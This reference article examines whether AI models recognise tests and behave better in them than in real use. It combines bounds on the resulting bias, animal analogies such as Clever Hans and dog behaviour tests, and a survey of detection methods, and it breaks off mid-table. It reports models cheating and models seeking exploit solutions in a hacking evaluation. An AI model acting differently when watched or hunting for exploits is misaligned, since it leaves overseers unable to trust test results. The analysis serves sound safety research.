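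The large test is worse than the small one in that its error is harder to see. Two cases in 35 unbiased trials would fit a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 19 percent, so the tester can see how uncertain the result is. With 10,000 biased runs, the tester gets a narrow interval around the wrong rate, and nothing in the data shows the bias.

In this sense, recognition might cancel the advantage of testing models over testing animals. If a fox can't tell the hand-feeding test from ordinary life, the breeder would learn as much about foxes by testing 35 of them once each, without copying or resetting any, as a tester learns about this model from 10,000 runs.

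### How large the gap can be

The 3.5-point gap came from numbers chosen for the example, and a real model's gap could be much smaller or much larger. However, the gap can't be larger than the detection margin of the best possible detector.

The reason is that a difference in conduct is itself a way to tell the two apart. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 10 percent of tests and 60 percent of real interactions. An observer who knows nothing about a session except whether the model misbehaved could call every well-behaved session a test and every other session real. The observer would be right about 90 percent of the tests and would wrongly call 40 percent of the real interactions tests. That is a detection margin of 0.5, exactly equal to the gap in conduct. A detector that makes the best use of everything the model had in front of it must do at least as well, because one thing it could do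 is run the model on the same input and watch what happens. Therefore

misconduct in real use − misconduct in tests ≤ best detection margin

The limit applies whatever causes the gap. If a model deletes more files in long tasks, and tests happen to be shorter than real tasks, it will delete fewer files in tests even if it doesn't suspect it is being tested. But a detector could then use the length of the task as a clue to whether it is a test.

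Researchers usually publish the AUROC rather than the margin, so the margin has to be estimated from the AUROC. The ROC curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of real interactions wrongly called tests on the horizontal axis and the share of tests correctly called tests on the vertical axis. It climbs from the bottom left corner of a unit square to the top right, and guessing gives the diagonal between those corners. The AUROC, *A*, is the area under the curve, and the best margin, *J*, is the curve's greatest height above the diagonal.

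Suppose first that the curve is concave, meaning that it bends only one way. It then never drops below the two straight lines that connect the point where it is highest above the diagonal to the bottom left and top right corners. The area under these lines is (1 + *J*)/2, so *A* is at least (1 + *J*)/2, and *J* is at most 2*A* − 1.

For the other limit, note that the curve never rises more than *J* above the diagonal and never leaves the square. The largest area it can have under those two restrictions is 1 − (1 − *J*)²/2. Solving for *J* gives the lower limit, and together the two limits are

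1 − √(2(1 − *A*)) ≤ *J* ≤ 2*A* − 1

Li and colleagues compared twelve models on their full set of transcripts, and the highest AUROC was 0.89. For that value, the formula gives a best margin between 0.53 and 0.78. If no detector could score above 0.89 on those transcripts, a model's rate of misconduct in use could exceed its rate in tests by at most 78 percentage points.

The concavity condition matters in small samples. The ten transcripts in the first section had an AUROC of 0.76, which would cap the margin at 0.52 if their curve were concave, yet their margin was 0.6. Their curve is not concave because the model gave its second-highest rating to a real interaction. An ideal detector's curve would be concave because it would flag transcripts in order of how strongly the evidence points to a test, so each loosening of the cut-off would bring in a smaller proportion of tests than the one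 before.

Seventy-eight points is an upper limit, not an estimate. A model could reach it only by misbehaving every time it took a situation to be real and never when it took one to be a test. The invented model above had a margin of at least 0.7, and its gap was 0.035, at most a twentieth of that.

The ceiling does not help with rare misconduct, because a model that misbehaves at most 5 percent of the time has a gap of at most 5 points whatever its AUROC. To guarantee a gap below one point from the AUROC alone, a tester would have to reduce it to 0.505 and then prove that it was that low. With as many transcripts as Li and colleagues used, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.02, four times the 0.005 difference from chance that the tester needs to measure. A model could also misbehave only in the few real interactions that look least like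 tests, where it is almost certain to be right that it isn't being tested. Those few would barely affect the AUROC, which averages over all interactions.

The true ceiling may also be higher than 78 points, because a measured AUROC can understate what the best detector would achieve. Li and colleagues asked models whether a transcript came from a test, but to avoid overestimating awareness they did not train the models to recognise tests. They also found that using the same questions for every model can lower the score by up to 0.08, so they picked questions for each model separately. The method also depends on honest answers, so a model that hid its suspicions would score too low. If the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.95, the ceiling would rise to 90 points. Both this calculation and the 35-trial one are original to this reference.

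### Where the argument can fail

Recognition cancels the advantage only if three conditions hold, any of which can fail: the model recognises tests, it behaves differently as a result, and the tester cannot correct for the difference.

A model may fail to tell tests from real use because the tests are realistic enough, or because it is too suspicious in real use. If the invented model suspected a test in 80 percent of real use as well as in 80 percent of tests, its rate of misconduct would be 1.0 percent in both, and the test would be accurate. How often a model says or thinks it is in a test therefore needs to be compared with how often it does so in real use. A rise from 50 to 80 percent in tests would be a problem for the tester if nothing changed in real use, but harmless if suspicion rose just as much there.

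A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which adding one line about testing cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but by the previous version only from 57 to 53 percent. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved that, a model could recognise every test without making the results less valid.

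Developers don't yet measure the effect of recognising a test as well as they measure recognition itself. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of test transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company offers little or no estimate of which way those choices leaned or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether the bias is 3.5 points, a tenth of a point or zero.

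A model that recognises a test might also behave worse, because it may conclude that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, as Li and colleagues point out. If the invented case is reversed, so that the model misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 1 percent otherwise, the tester sees misbehaviour 4.2 percent of the time and users see it 1.4 percent of the time. The test result is still biased, but in a direction that would make a developer who acted on it too cautious rather than not cautious enough.

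A test setting doesn't guarantee good conduct. Kumari recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its models became so focused on solving ExploitGym, an internal hacking evaluation, that they went looking for the solutions. This episode led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not conclude that the models had recognised a test, so the case can't settle how recognition affects behaviour. But testers did find serious misconduct in a setting that, on the pessimistic view, should have hidden it.

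If recognising a test only ever makes a model misbehave less, recognition doesn't weaken a bad result as evidence. The tester in the invented case can safely say that users will meet misconduct at least 1.0 percent of the time, and 10,000 runs make that lower bound very firm. But the tester can't say that the rate is no higher, so the argument matters most when a developer wants to use a good test result as a reason to release a model.

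The remaining option is to correct the measured rate, which would be simple if the tester somehow knew that the model recognises 80 percent of tests, suspects a test in 10 percent of real use and never misbehaves under suspicion. Dividing 1.0 percent by 0.20 gives the rate when the model does not suspect a test, and multiplying by 0.90 gives 4.5 percent, the true rate in real use. The correction magnifies the random error along with the result, but the 10,000 runs would still be worth about 2,100 unbiased trials, compared with 35 before correction. A tester who can measure recognition and its effects therefore recovers about a fifth of the value the runs would have had without recognition.

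The measurements would have to be accurate, however. A tester who estimated recognition at 70 percent instead of 80 would arrive at 3.0 percent, and one who estimated it at 90 percent would arrive at 9.0 percent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

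## Do animals tell a test from ordinary life?

The comparison between 10,000 runs of a model and 35 foxes assumed that a fox treats the experimenter's hand like anyone else's. If it doesn't, the breeder has the same problem as the model's tester. Researchers have known for over a century that animals can behave differently in a test for reasons unrelated to the trait being tested. An animal may react to the tester, to the chance that someone can see it, or to the place.

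### Cues from the tester

In 1904 a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed able to read, do sums and work out dates, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to think. In *Clever Hans* (1911), Pfungst describes testing the horse on each kind of problem, sometimes with a questioner who knew the answer and sometimes when nobody present knew it. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that tiredness could not explain the horse's failures when nobody knew the answer.

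| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

To find the source of the answers, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand where the horse could hear but not see him. Hans answered correctly in 89 percent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he certainly couldn't. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans started tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Questioners did this without meaning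 to, and onlookers who didn't know about the movements never noticed them. Once Pfungst knew the signals, he could make Hans give any answer.

Hans also looked for the cue, straining to see the questioner and tearing at his lines when anyone tried to tie him. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, the observers often couldn't tell whether he had peered around the edge. He answered correctly in 24 percent of the 25 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner and in 72 percent of the 39 doubtful ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which Hans couldn't see the questioner. By that count, Hans answered 34 of 64 questions correctly without seeing the questioner, which would have been good evidence that he could think.

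The standard remedy is blinding, which means keeping the person who handles the subject ignorant of anything the subject might pick up from them. Blinding works even against cues nobody has identified. Before Pfungst suspected that head movements were involved, trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer had already shown that Hans was relying on cues from the questioner.

Dogs that search for drugs or explosives raise the same problem, because a handler always works with the dog. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) found that scent dogs' reported alerts followed their handlers' beliefs about where the scent was. The paper mentions two possible explanations. The handler may unintentionally prompt the dog to alert, or may report an alert that the dog didn't give. Hiding the scent's location from the handler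 prevents both errors.

Blinding the handler doesn't remove a cue that is in the test material itself. *Working Dogs*, an editorial introducing a set of studies, describes a team that was training dogs to detect disease from urine. The dogs' performance dropped sharply, and the team traced the drop to whether someone had put a testing dipstick in the sample. This small difference had helped the dogs during their initial training.

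Blinding also doesn't help when the animal reacts to who the tester is. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine detection dogs worked with two handlers and found a significantly smaller share of the targets with the second. Three of the nine did not work for the second handler at all. Dogs that spent more time distracted found fewer targets (correlation −0.92). A dog's score with one handler therefore does little to predict how it would perform for a new one, even if both handlers follow the rules perfectly.

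Rodents react to people too. Sorge and colleagues reported in 2014 that rodents' responses to pain changed when the experimenter was a man. A later experiment, *Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats*, found that male and female rats reacted differently to a male experimenter and that the effect did not fade over 14 days, even though experimenters had handled the animals for ten days beforehand. T-shirts that a man had worn gave inconsistent results, unlike in earlier work, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from smell rather than sight. Researchers can't hide a person's sex from a rat, but they can record who ran each trial and avoid having men test one group and women the other.

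### Being watched

Hans needed to see the questioner because he used the questioner's head movements as a cue to stop. Other animals seem to care whether someone can see *them*, which is closer to the worry about AI models. For example, a dog that steals only when nobody is looking will not steal during a test if the tester is in the room watching it.

In an experiment by Kaminski, Pitsch and Tomasello (2013), an experimenter forbade dogs to take food. According to the review *Canine perspective-taking*, the dogs stole significantly more in a dark room than when one spotlight lit the experimenter and another lit the food. The review adds that this comparison alone isn't very exciting, because it has a simpler explanation. A dog in the dark can't see the experimenter and may steal because the experimenter seems to be gone.

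Other experiments try to separate what the dog can see from what the person can see. In one that the review describes, dogs chose between two pieces of forbidden food, one behind a barrier that hid it from the owner and one behind a transparent barrier. Overall, the dogs went first for the hidden piece. But the preference came from breeds bred for independent work, such as sight hounds and sled dogs. Shepherds, retrievers and other cooperative breeds showed no preference, so a result for one kind of dog may not hold for another.

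In *Canine perspective taking: Anticipating the behavior of an unseen human* (2025), dogs could hear an experimenter chopping carrots but couldn't see her. Of 36 dogs, 28 went first for the plate that she couldn't see from where she sat, even though it was nearer to the sound of her chopping. Dogs that heard street noise instead showed no such preference. The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that the dogs had learned to associate the sound of chopping with a person. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) gives some reason for caution. In that study, dogs explored new kinds of barrier but did not use that experience to work out what a person could see, even when there was forbidden food to steal.

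Ravens have done better at a similar task. They hide food for later, and a bird that does this in view of a rival may have its food stolen. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, set out to show that ravens respond to the possibility that a rival can see them, not just to where a visible rival is looking. They tested ten hand-raised ravens in two adjoining rooms separated by a wall with covered windows.

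First, the researchers recorded how each bird hid food while a rival watched through open windows, and while the windows were covered and the bird could only hear the rival. With a rival watching, the birds finished hiding their food sooner and went back less often to improve the hiding place. Next, a person taught each bird to look through a small peephole in a cover and find food that the person had hidden on the other side. One bird was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out. In the test, the covers were closed, one peephole was open, and a hidden loudspeaker played raven sounds in the next room, which had no raven in it.

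The nine birds behaved much as they had when a rival could see them. They finished hiding food sooner than when the peephole was closed, and returned less often to improve the hiding place. The birds had used a peephole to look at someone else's food, and apparently inferred that a rival could use one to look at theirs. But as a group they did not avoid the part of the room visible through the open peephole. They made an average of 1.78 hiding places in view and 2.78 out of view, a difference that could easily be chance. The similarity to the open-window condition is also uncertain. The researchers found no significant difference, but with nine birds they could have missed a real one, and the difference in time to finish hiding was fairly close to significant (*p* = 0.08).

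For most purposes, researchers can watch without the animal knowing, with a hidden camera or from another room. A dog that steals when nobody is looking then has no sign that it is being watched, unless the camera makes a noise the dog has learned to recognise.

### Learned context

A trainer can also misjudge an animal because the animal has learned something about a place. Psychologists study this with extinction, in which they stop rewarding a learned response until it fades. A rat that has learned that a tone means food will go to the food cup when it hears the tone, but it eventually stops going if the tone keeps sounding without food.

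A change of room can bring back the rat's response to the tone, which suggests that the rat had not forgotten it. This effect is called renewal. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* explains that a "context" in these experiments is the set of background features that stay the same throughout a session, such as the floor, walls, light and smell. Researchers change these features to make a second context.

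*SSCC TD*, which simulates several such experiments on a computer, describes the design of a classic one by Bouton and Peck. In chamber A, the animals heard a tone and received food 40 times. They then heard the tone without food 28 times, some in chamber A and others in chamber B. When the researchers returned the second group to chamber A and sounded the tone, the animals' response to it came back. Bouton, in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that during extinction, the trials without food, the animal learns to hold the response back but keeps what it learned first. The new learning is specific to the context where it happened.

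Of the animal results, this one most resembles a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. A dog that learned at home to lunge at visitors may stop doing so at a training school and start again when it goes home. The trainer could test the dog at the school every day for a year and never see it lunge. This can happen even if the dog doesn't know what a test is or want to mislead anyone.

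However, renewal is less consistent than this example suggests, because leaving the place where extinction happened doesn't always bring the response back. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* compared three versions of renewal in rats that had learned to expect alcohol or sugar. The response returned reliably when the rats went back to the chamber where they had first learned it. When they moved to a third chamber instead, it returned in only some of them. When learning and extinction had both taken place in one chamber, moving the rats to another did not bring the response back. If the same holds for dogs, lunging that began at home is less likely to return after training at home than after training at a school.

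*Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) notes that researchers have found renewal in pigeons and people as well as rats. Therapists therefore have reason to worry that a patient who loses a fear of spiders in the clinic may get it back elsewhere. The study also argues that a bird has to learn which features make up the context. This makes it harder to design a test around renewal, because an experimenter who matches the walls and the floor may miss the feature that matters to the bird.

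### What it costs in practice

Many animal shelters use a formal behaviour test to predict how a dog will act in a new home. Staff may, for example, reach into the dog's food bowl with a plastic hand on a pole or show it a toddler-sized doll. Some shelters put down dogs that growl or snap.

In *No better than flipping a coin*, Patronek and Bradley (2016) use a calculation, not a field study, to argue that shelter tests can't reliably predict which dogs will be aggressive at home. From surveys of owners and shelter records, they estimate that at most about 16 percent of the dogs that shelters test would growl, snap or bite at home in a way that caused a problem. They then calculate how often a positive result would be right for a given sensitivity (the share of problem dogs that the test flags) and specificity (the share of other dogs that it clears). Since nobody has established these figures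 for a shelter test, they borrow two pairs of values from research on predicting human crime and add an optimistic pair of their own.

| Source of the figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged dogs that are a problem at home | Cleared dogs that are not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting violent offences | 92% | 36% | 22% | 96% |
| Predicting any offence | 41% | 80% | 28% | 88% |
| Optimistic assumption | 85% | 85% | 52% | 97% |
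| A test that carries no information | – | – | 16% | 84% |

In the first case, the test flags about 69 of every 100 dogs, and 54 of those flagged would have caused no problem. Patronek and Bradley say that in every case more than 90 percent of the dogs that pass cause no problem, but the figure for the second case works out to 88 percent.

The last row of the table, which the paper does not include, shows what is wrong with the paper's title. If a shelter flagged dogs by flipping a coin, it would be right about 16 percent of the flagged dogs, because 16 percent of all the dogs are problem dogs. A test that is right about 52 percent of the dogs it flags is much better than a coin. It may still be a bad reason to kill a dog, since nearly half of the flagged dogs would have caused no trouble. The first row supports the title better, because there the test barely improves on chance.

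The borrowed figures may also be too low. Patronek and Bradley call 85 percent for both measures "wildly optimistic", but they describe a study by Planta and De Meester that came close. That study put 330 pet dogs through 16 short tests outdoors and compared the results with their behaviour at home over at least a year. Sensitivity and specificity were 84 and 81 percent, or 67 and 95 percent, depending on how strictly the researchers defined aggression. If 16 percent of dogs were problem dogs, a positive result would be right about 46 or 72 percent of the time. But the dogs in the study had not just lost their homes, so a shelter can't expect to do as well. Patronek and Bradley both declare their paid roles with the National Canine Research Council as a conflict of interest.

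Follow-up studies of real shelter dogs have found that behaviour tests only partly predict how dogs behave at home. For *Abilities of Canine Shelter Behavioral Evaluations and Owner Surrender Profiles to Predict*, McGuire, Orantes and colleagues (2020) contacted the adopters of 139 dogs from a shelter in New York State, 20 of which had guarded food or toys in the shelter's test. These 20 were significantly more likely than the others to guard things at home in several situations, but more than half of them did not. McGuire and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Marder and colleagues, in which 11 of the 20 dogs that failed a food test (55 percent) were aggressive over food at home, compared with 17 of the 77 that passed (22 percent), so the test was informative but not accurate enough to decide what should happen to any one dog.

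Clay, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Do Behaviour Assessments in a Shelter Predict the Behaviour of Dogs Post-Adoption?*, followed 123 dogs from a shelter in Queensland. The shelter's test predicted friendliness, fear and anxiety a month after adoption, but not aggression, food guarding or distress at being left alone. The researchers note that they couldn't tell whether the test predicts these problems, because the shelter did not rehome the dogs that showed them. Other studies have the same limitation. In one that Patronek and Bradley review, about 41 percent of the dogs that passed a shelter's test went on to lunge, growl, snap or bite within 13 months, but nobody could compare them with the dogs that failed, because the shelter had put those dogs down.

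Some of the failures look like the effects described above. Poulsen, Lisle and Phillips (2010), in *An Evaluation of a Behaviour Assessment*, had a different assessor retest 39 dogs about 80 days after they went to new homes. The two sets of results correlated only for the parts of the test that involved no direct contact with the assessor. This would fit the dogs responding partly to the particular person, although the change of home could also have affected the parts with contact more. Patronek and Bradley instead emphasise the shelter, where a dog that has lost its home and is surrounded by strangers and noise may growl out of fear. They also cite a study in which adopters, against the shelter's advice, picked up the food bowl while the dog was eating. Dogs that had guarded food in the shelter often didn't react.

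Some researchers still defend the tests. Paterson, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *In defense of canine behavioral assessments in shelters*, concede that the tests predict problem behaviour less well than friendliness, but outline positive uses for them. *Welfare Under Transient Pressure* (2026), a review, is less favourable and cites several studies that found no correlation between a dog's behaviour in the test and its behaviour after adoption. The two sides mostly disagree about what a shelter should do with a weak test. The ASPCA's *Position Statement on Shelter Dog Behavior Assessments* recommends gathering information from several sources, including the previous owner. That is sensible, but owners' reports are also limited. McGuire and colleagues found that more than half of the dogs described by their owners as guarding things did not do so in their new homes.

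Shelter tests often make a dog look worse than it is, whereas the usual fear about AI models is that tests make them look better. Either error does the same statistical damage. But nobody explains the shelter results by supposing that the dog realized the plastic hand was fake.

### What the animals lack

These animals all respond to a specific cue, such as a head movement, a handler, an open peephole or the floor of a chamber. If a tester removes the cue, the difference in behaviour disappears, as it did when Pfungst used large enough blinders. Evaluation awareness in language models isn't tied to one feature. The models that Li and colleagues studied could identify tests without being trained to do so, which suggests that they had some general concept of a test.

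A model may also act on what it believes a test measures, as Hsu and Arnesen's agents did. Clever Hans had no comparable belief. He had learned signals for when to start and stop tapping, and they worked whether the question was about arithmetic, spelling or the calendar. He didn't need to know the subject, and Pfungst got correct answers from him without asking the question.

The ravens come closest to a general idea, because they applied what they had learned about looking through a peephole to a new situation. But the idea was that a rival might see them, which is an ordinary danger in a raven's life, and there is no sign that they thought of the situation as an experiment. They had gone through observation and cognitive tests since they fledged, and the trial with the loudspeaker was highly artificial, yet they were not visibly suspicious of it. Bugnyar and colleagues considered whether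 the birds might have noticed that the sounds were recordings. They reasoned that a strange noise would have made the ravens cautious in general, but the birds still hid food and went back to look at it as usual.

Animals can behave differently in a test than in ordinary life, so trainers and breeders face a serious problem of external validity, and they can't copy or reset the animal to deal with it. Animals may still be naive subjects in the sense that they don't carry a general suspicion of tests from one test to the next. If so, a tester who finds and removes the cue that gives the test away can expect the problem to stay fixed until the animal learns another cue. A tester can't expect this with a subject that has a general idea of tests, because the subject may recognise the next version from some other feature.

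### An experiment on transfer

None of the experiments described here was designed to find out whether an animal with long experience of tests treats an unfamiliar test as another of the same kind. Researchers could investigate this by randomly assigning young dogs to two groups. For a year, one group would take many different tests of self-control, each with a new room, new people and new equipment, and would be rewarded for holding back. The other group would spend as much time with strangers in unfamiliar rooms and get as much food, but nothing would depend on how they behaved.

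At the end of the year, each dog would face one new temptation, such as a sausage on a low table that it has been told not to touch. Half of the dogs in each group would face it in a new test, with a stranger setting out equipment that none of them had seen or smelled. The other half would face it at home, where the owner would put the sausage down in the kitchen and leave while a hidden camera recorded.

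A strange room could make any dog hesitate, so experienced dogs holding back more in the test than at home doesn't by itself show that they recognise tests. The untested dogs show how much hesitation the room causes. The evidence for transfer is how much larger the difference between test and home is among the experienced dogs than among the untested ones.

The experiment would be expensive. Suppose that 60 percent of the dogs take the sausage in every condition except one, and that only 30 percent of the experienced dogs take it in the test. With the same error limits as in the earlier sample-size formula, the number of dogs needed in each of the four conditions is

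*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.21) / 0.30² ≈ 81

That makes about 324 dogs, half of which would already have had a year of testing. Testing every dog both at home and in the new test would require fewer dogs, but then a dog's first encounter with the sausage could affect its second.

A positive result would show that dogs can form a general idea of a test, but not that they can guess what a test measures. To test the second ability, the researchers would have to give the experienced dogs two kinds of test during the year, one that rewards holding back and one that rewards persistence, such as working at a stuck lid. They would then give each dog a new example of one kind and see whether it held back or persisted as the test required. Only the dog's behaviour before its first reward would count, because after that it could be learning the new test.

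## How well do models tell a test from real use?

Researchers can ask a language model whether it thinks it is being tested, which they can't do with a dog. They can also read the reasoning it writes while it works, or look in its internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. These three methods often give different results for the same model, because each can miss recognition that another detects.

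### Asking the model

Needham and colleagues built the first benchmark for this ability in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, nine leading models had to say whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test. AUROC scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task. The older Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) included similar questions about short excerpts.

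Li and colleagues' EvalDetectBench adds newer tests and more varied records of real use. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions, and the share of answers that point to a test is the transcript's rating. Most questions ask directly whether the conversation was a test, but a few are indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone in the real world. The researchers chose each model's questions by trying every combination of up to five from a pool of 20 on a fifth of the transcripts and keeping the best set.

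The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest in its family. Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.88 to 0.89, but its first model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is small and its last, Claude Opus 4.6, is large, so the rise could come from newer training, larger size or both. The last step is also no bigger than the sampling error, which is about 0.01 for this many transcripts. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

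The scores depend partly on the mix of transcripts in the collection. About three quarters of the test transcripts are chats, compared with a little over half of the real ones. A model that called every chat a test and every agentic session real would score 0.60, rather than the 0.50 expected from random guessing. There is no sign that the models do this, but a score of 0.80 on one collection still isn't directly comparable with 0.80 on another.

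Li and colleagues found a less obvious bias, which comes from who wrote the transcripts. Records of real use come from whatever model people were using, and each model has its own style. If a different model wrote the test transcripts, a rater could tell the two apart by style alone. To measure this effect, the researchers took real coding sessions from six models and had each of the six rate all of them. All six rated the sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. On a scale from 0 to 1, those sessions averaged 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT sessions and 0.60 for Gemini sessions. Which model wrote a session explained 11.25 percent of the variation in the ratings, and in an unbiased collection it would explain none. Having another model rewrite up to nine of the last messages barely reduced the bias.

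The researchers recommend using real transcripts from models in the same family as the one being studied, and offer a statistical correction for when such transcripts aren't available. The scores from 0.76 to 0.89 don't include this correction.

Asking a model whether a transcript is a test can also make it suspect one. If the question raises the model's ratings of all transcripts equally, their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But the question might raise the ratings of ambiguous real conversations more than those of obvious tests, which would change the AUROC. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested.

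How well a model tells a test from real use can depend on how "test" is defined. On transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never said that the purpose was to measure the model's performance. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from live use, it usually said a benchmark. Both answers are reasonable, since the transcripts showed practical tasks that had been made into a test.

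### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's reasoning shows whether it thinks about tests without being asked. This is closer to what a tester wants to know, but how often it does so depends heavily on which tests the researchers run. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that the model called out its testers or refused to answer about 13 percent of the time. Li and colleagues cite the model's system card, the developer's report on the model and its test results, as showing that stated awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

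Models can also comment more often on being tested for reasons that have little to do with recognizing a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made such comments about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the newer model refusing more requests and wording its refusals differently.

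The larger problem is that models may recognize a test without saying so. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but their behavior doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware of being tested.

### Looking inside

A probe can detect a model's recognition of a test even when the model never mentions it. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each of the model's layers, they averaged the difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt to get a direction, then measured how far the activity from other prompts lay along it. At the best layer, the probe separated questions in an honesty test from real users' messages to a chatbot with an AUROC above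 0.7 in all six models.

Real messages also differ from test questions in length, spelling and tone, and a probe could be responding to any of these. A randomly chosen direction does not work as well, but the probe's direction could still mostly track style.

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether models mentioned a test more often on prompts that the probe scored as more test-like. The rank correlation was below 0.19 for every model, but it could not have been high because the models rarely mentioned tests. If each answer counts separately, perfect agreement would give a correlation of about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often and only 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least. Qwen3-32B's correlation of 0.188 is nearly half of its possible maximum, though a random direction reached 0.134. The experiment therefore gives little sign of a link, but it could easily have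 missed one.

When the researchers pushed the models' activity toward the test end of the direction, three of the four models mentioned tests more often. The direction can therefore influence what a model says, even if it normally doesn't.

### Does recognition grow with size?

Two studies using nearly the same probes and the same kind of test items came to opposite conclusions about size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported on 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They concluded that recognition follows a power law, a smooth curve that would let researchers forecast it in larger models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such curve. Manek used 400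 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset and also asked each model to classify them. The results for two of the three families were these:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
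| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |

With 400 items, the sampling error of each AUROC is about 0.025, so some of the differences among the Qwen models could be due to chance. But the fall of 0.17 among the Gemma models is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The studies disagree mainly because they looked at different models. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because its results looked anomalous and it might have seen test data in training. Their appendix shows that Qwen's recognition of tests did not rise with size. Of the families they kept, only Gemma 3 had more than two sizes, and its largest model was an outlier in the layer-by-layer results. Their curve of recognition against size therefore depends largely on comparisons between families. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the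 test items and found none, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out. The studies may also score probes differently. Chaudhary and colleagues scored a probe by its distance from 0.5 in either direction, so one that consistently got the answer backwards would count as strong.

The last two columns of the table use different scales, but the relationship between AUROC and the detection margin allows a rough comparison. For the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, an AUROC of 0.79 means the probe could classify at least 67 percent of the items correctly at the best cut-off. When asked whether an item was a test, the model did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues treat a model's accuracy when asked as an upper limit on its recognition of tests, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice by itself. Manek's result suggests some caution about applying this limit to small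 models, whose internal activity may contain information that their answers don't.

Size may also affect which clues a model uses. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90 percent of the reasons they gave were about formatting or details that looked made up, such as multiple-choice options or a mock website. In models with around 12 billion parameters, about 60 percent were of this kind, and about 35 percent involved recalling a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was for.

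A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but when Singh and Chaudhary measured how much each piece of text influenced the answer, the results fit the stated reasons. In Phi-3 Mini, 5 percent of the text carried about 70 percent of the influence, compared with about 45 percent in the larger Phi-3 Medium. The smallest models are a little like Clever Hans, in that a tester who found the few telltale phrases could remove most of what they rely on. This would work less well on the larger models because they draw on more of the prompt.

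### The newest models

The leading models are probably much larger than any of these, and outsiders can't open most of them. What the public knows about their awareness comes mainly from their developers and from testers with special access. Press reports and summaries give these figures:

| Model | What the testers counted | Share of test transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs that the model suspected a test | About 29% |
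| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Signs of awareness in Apollo Research's tests | 41.1% |
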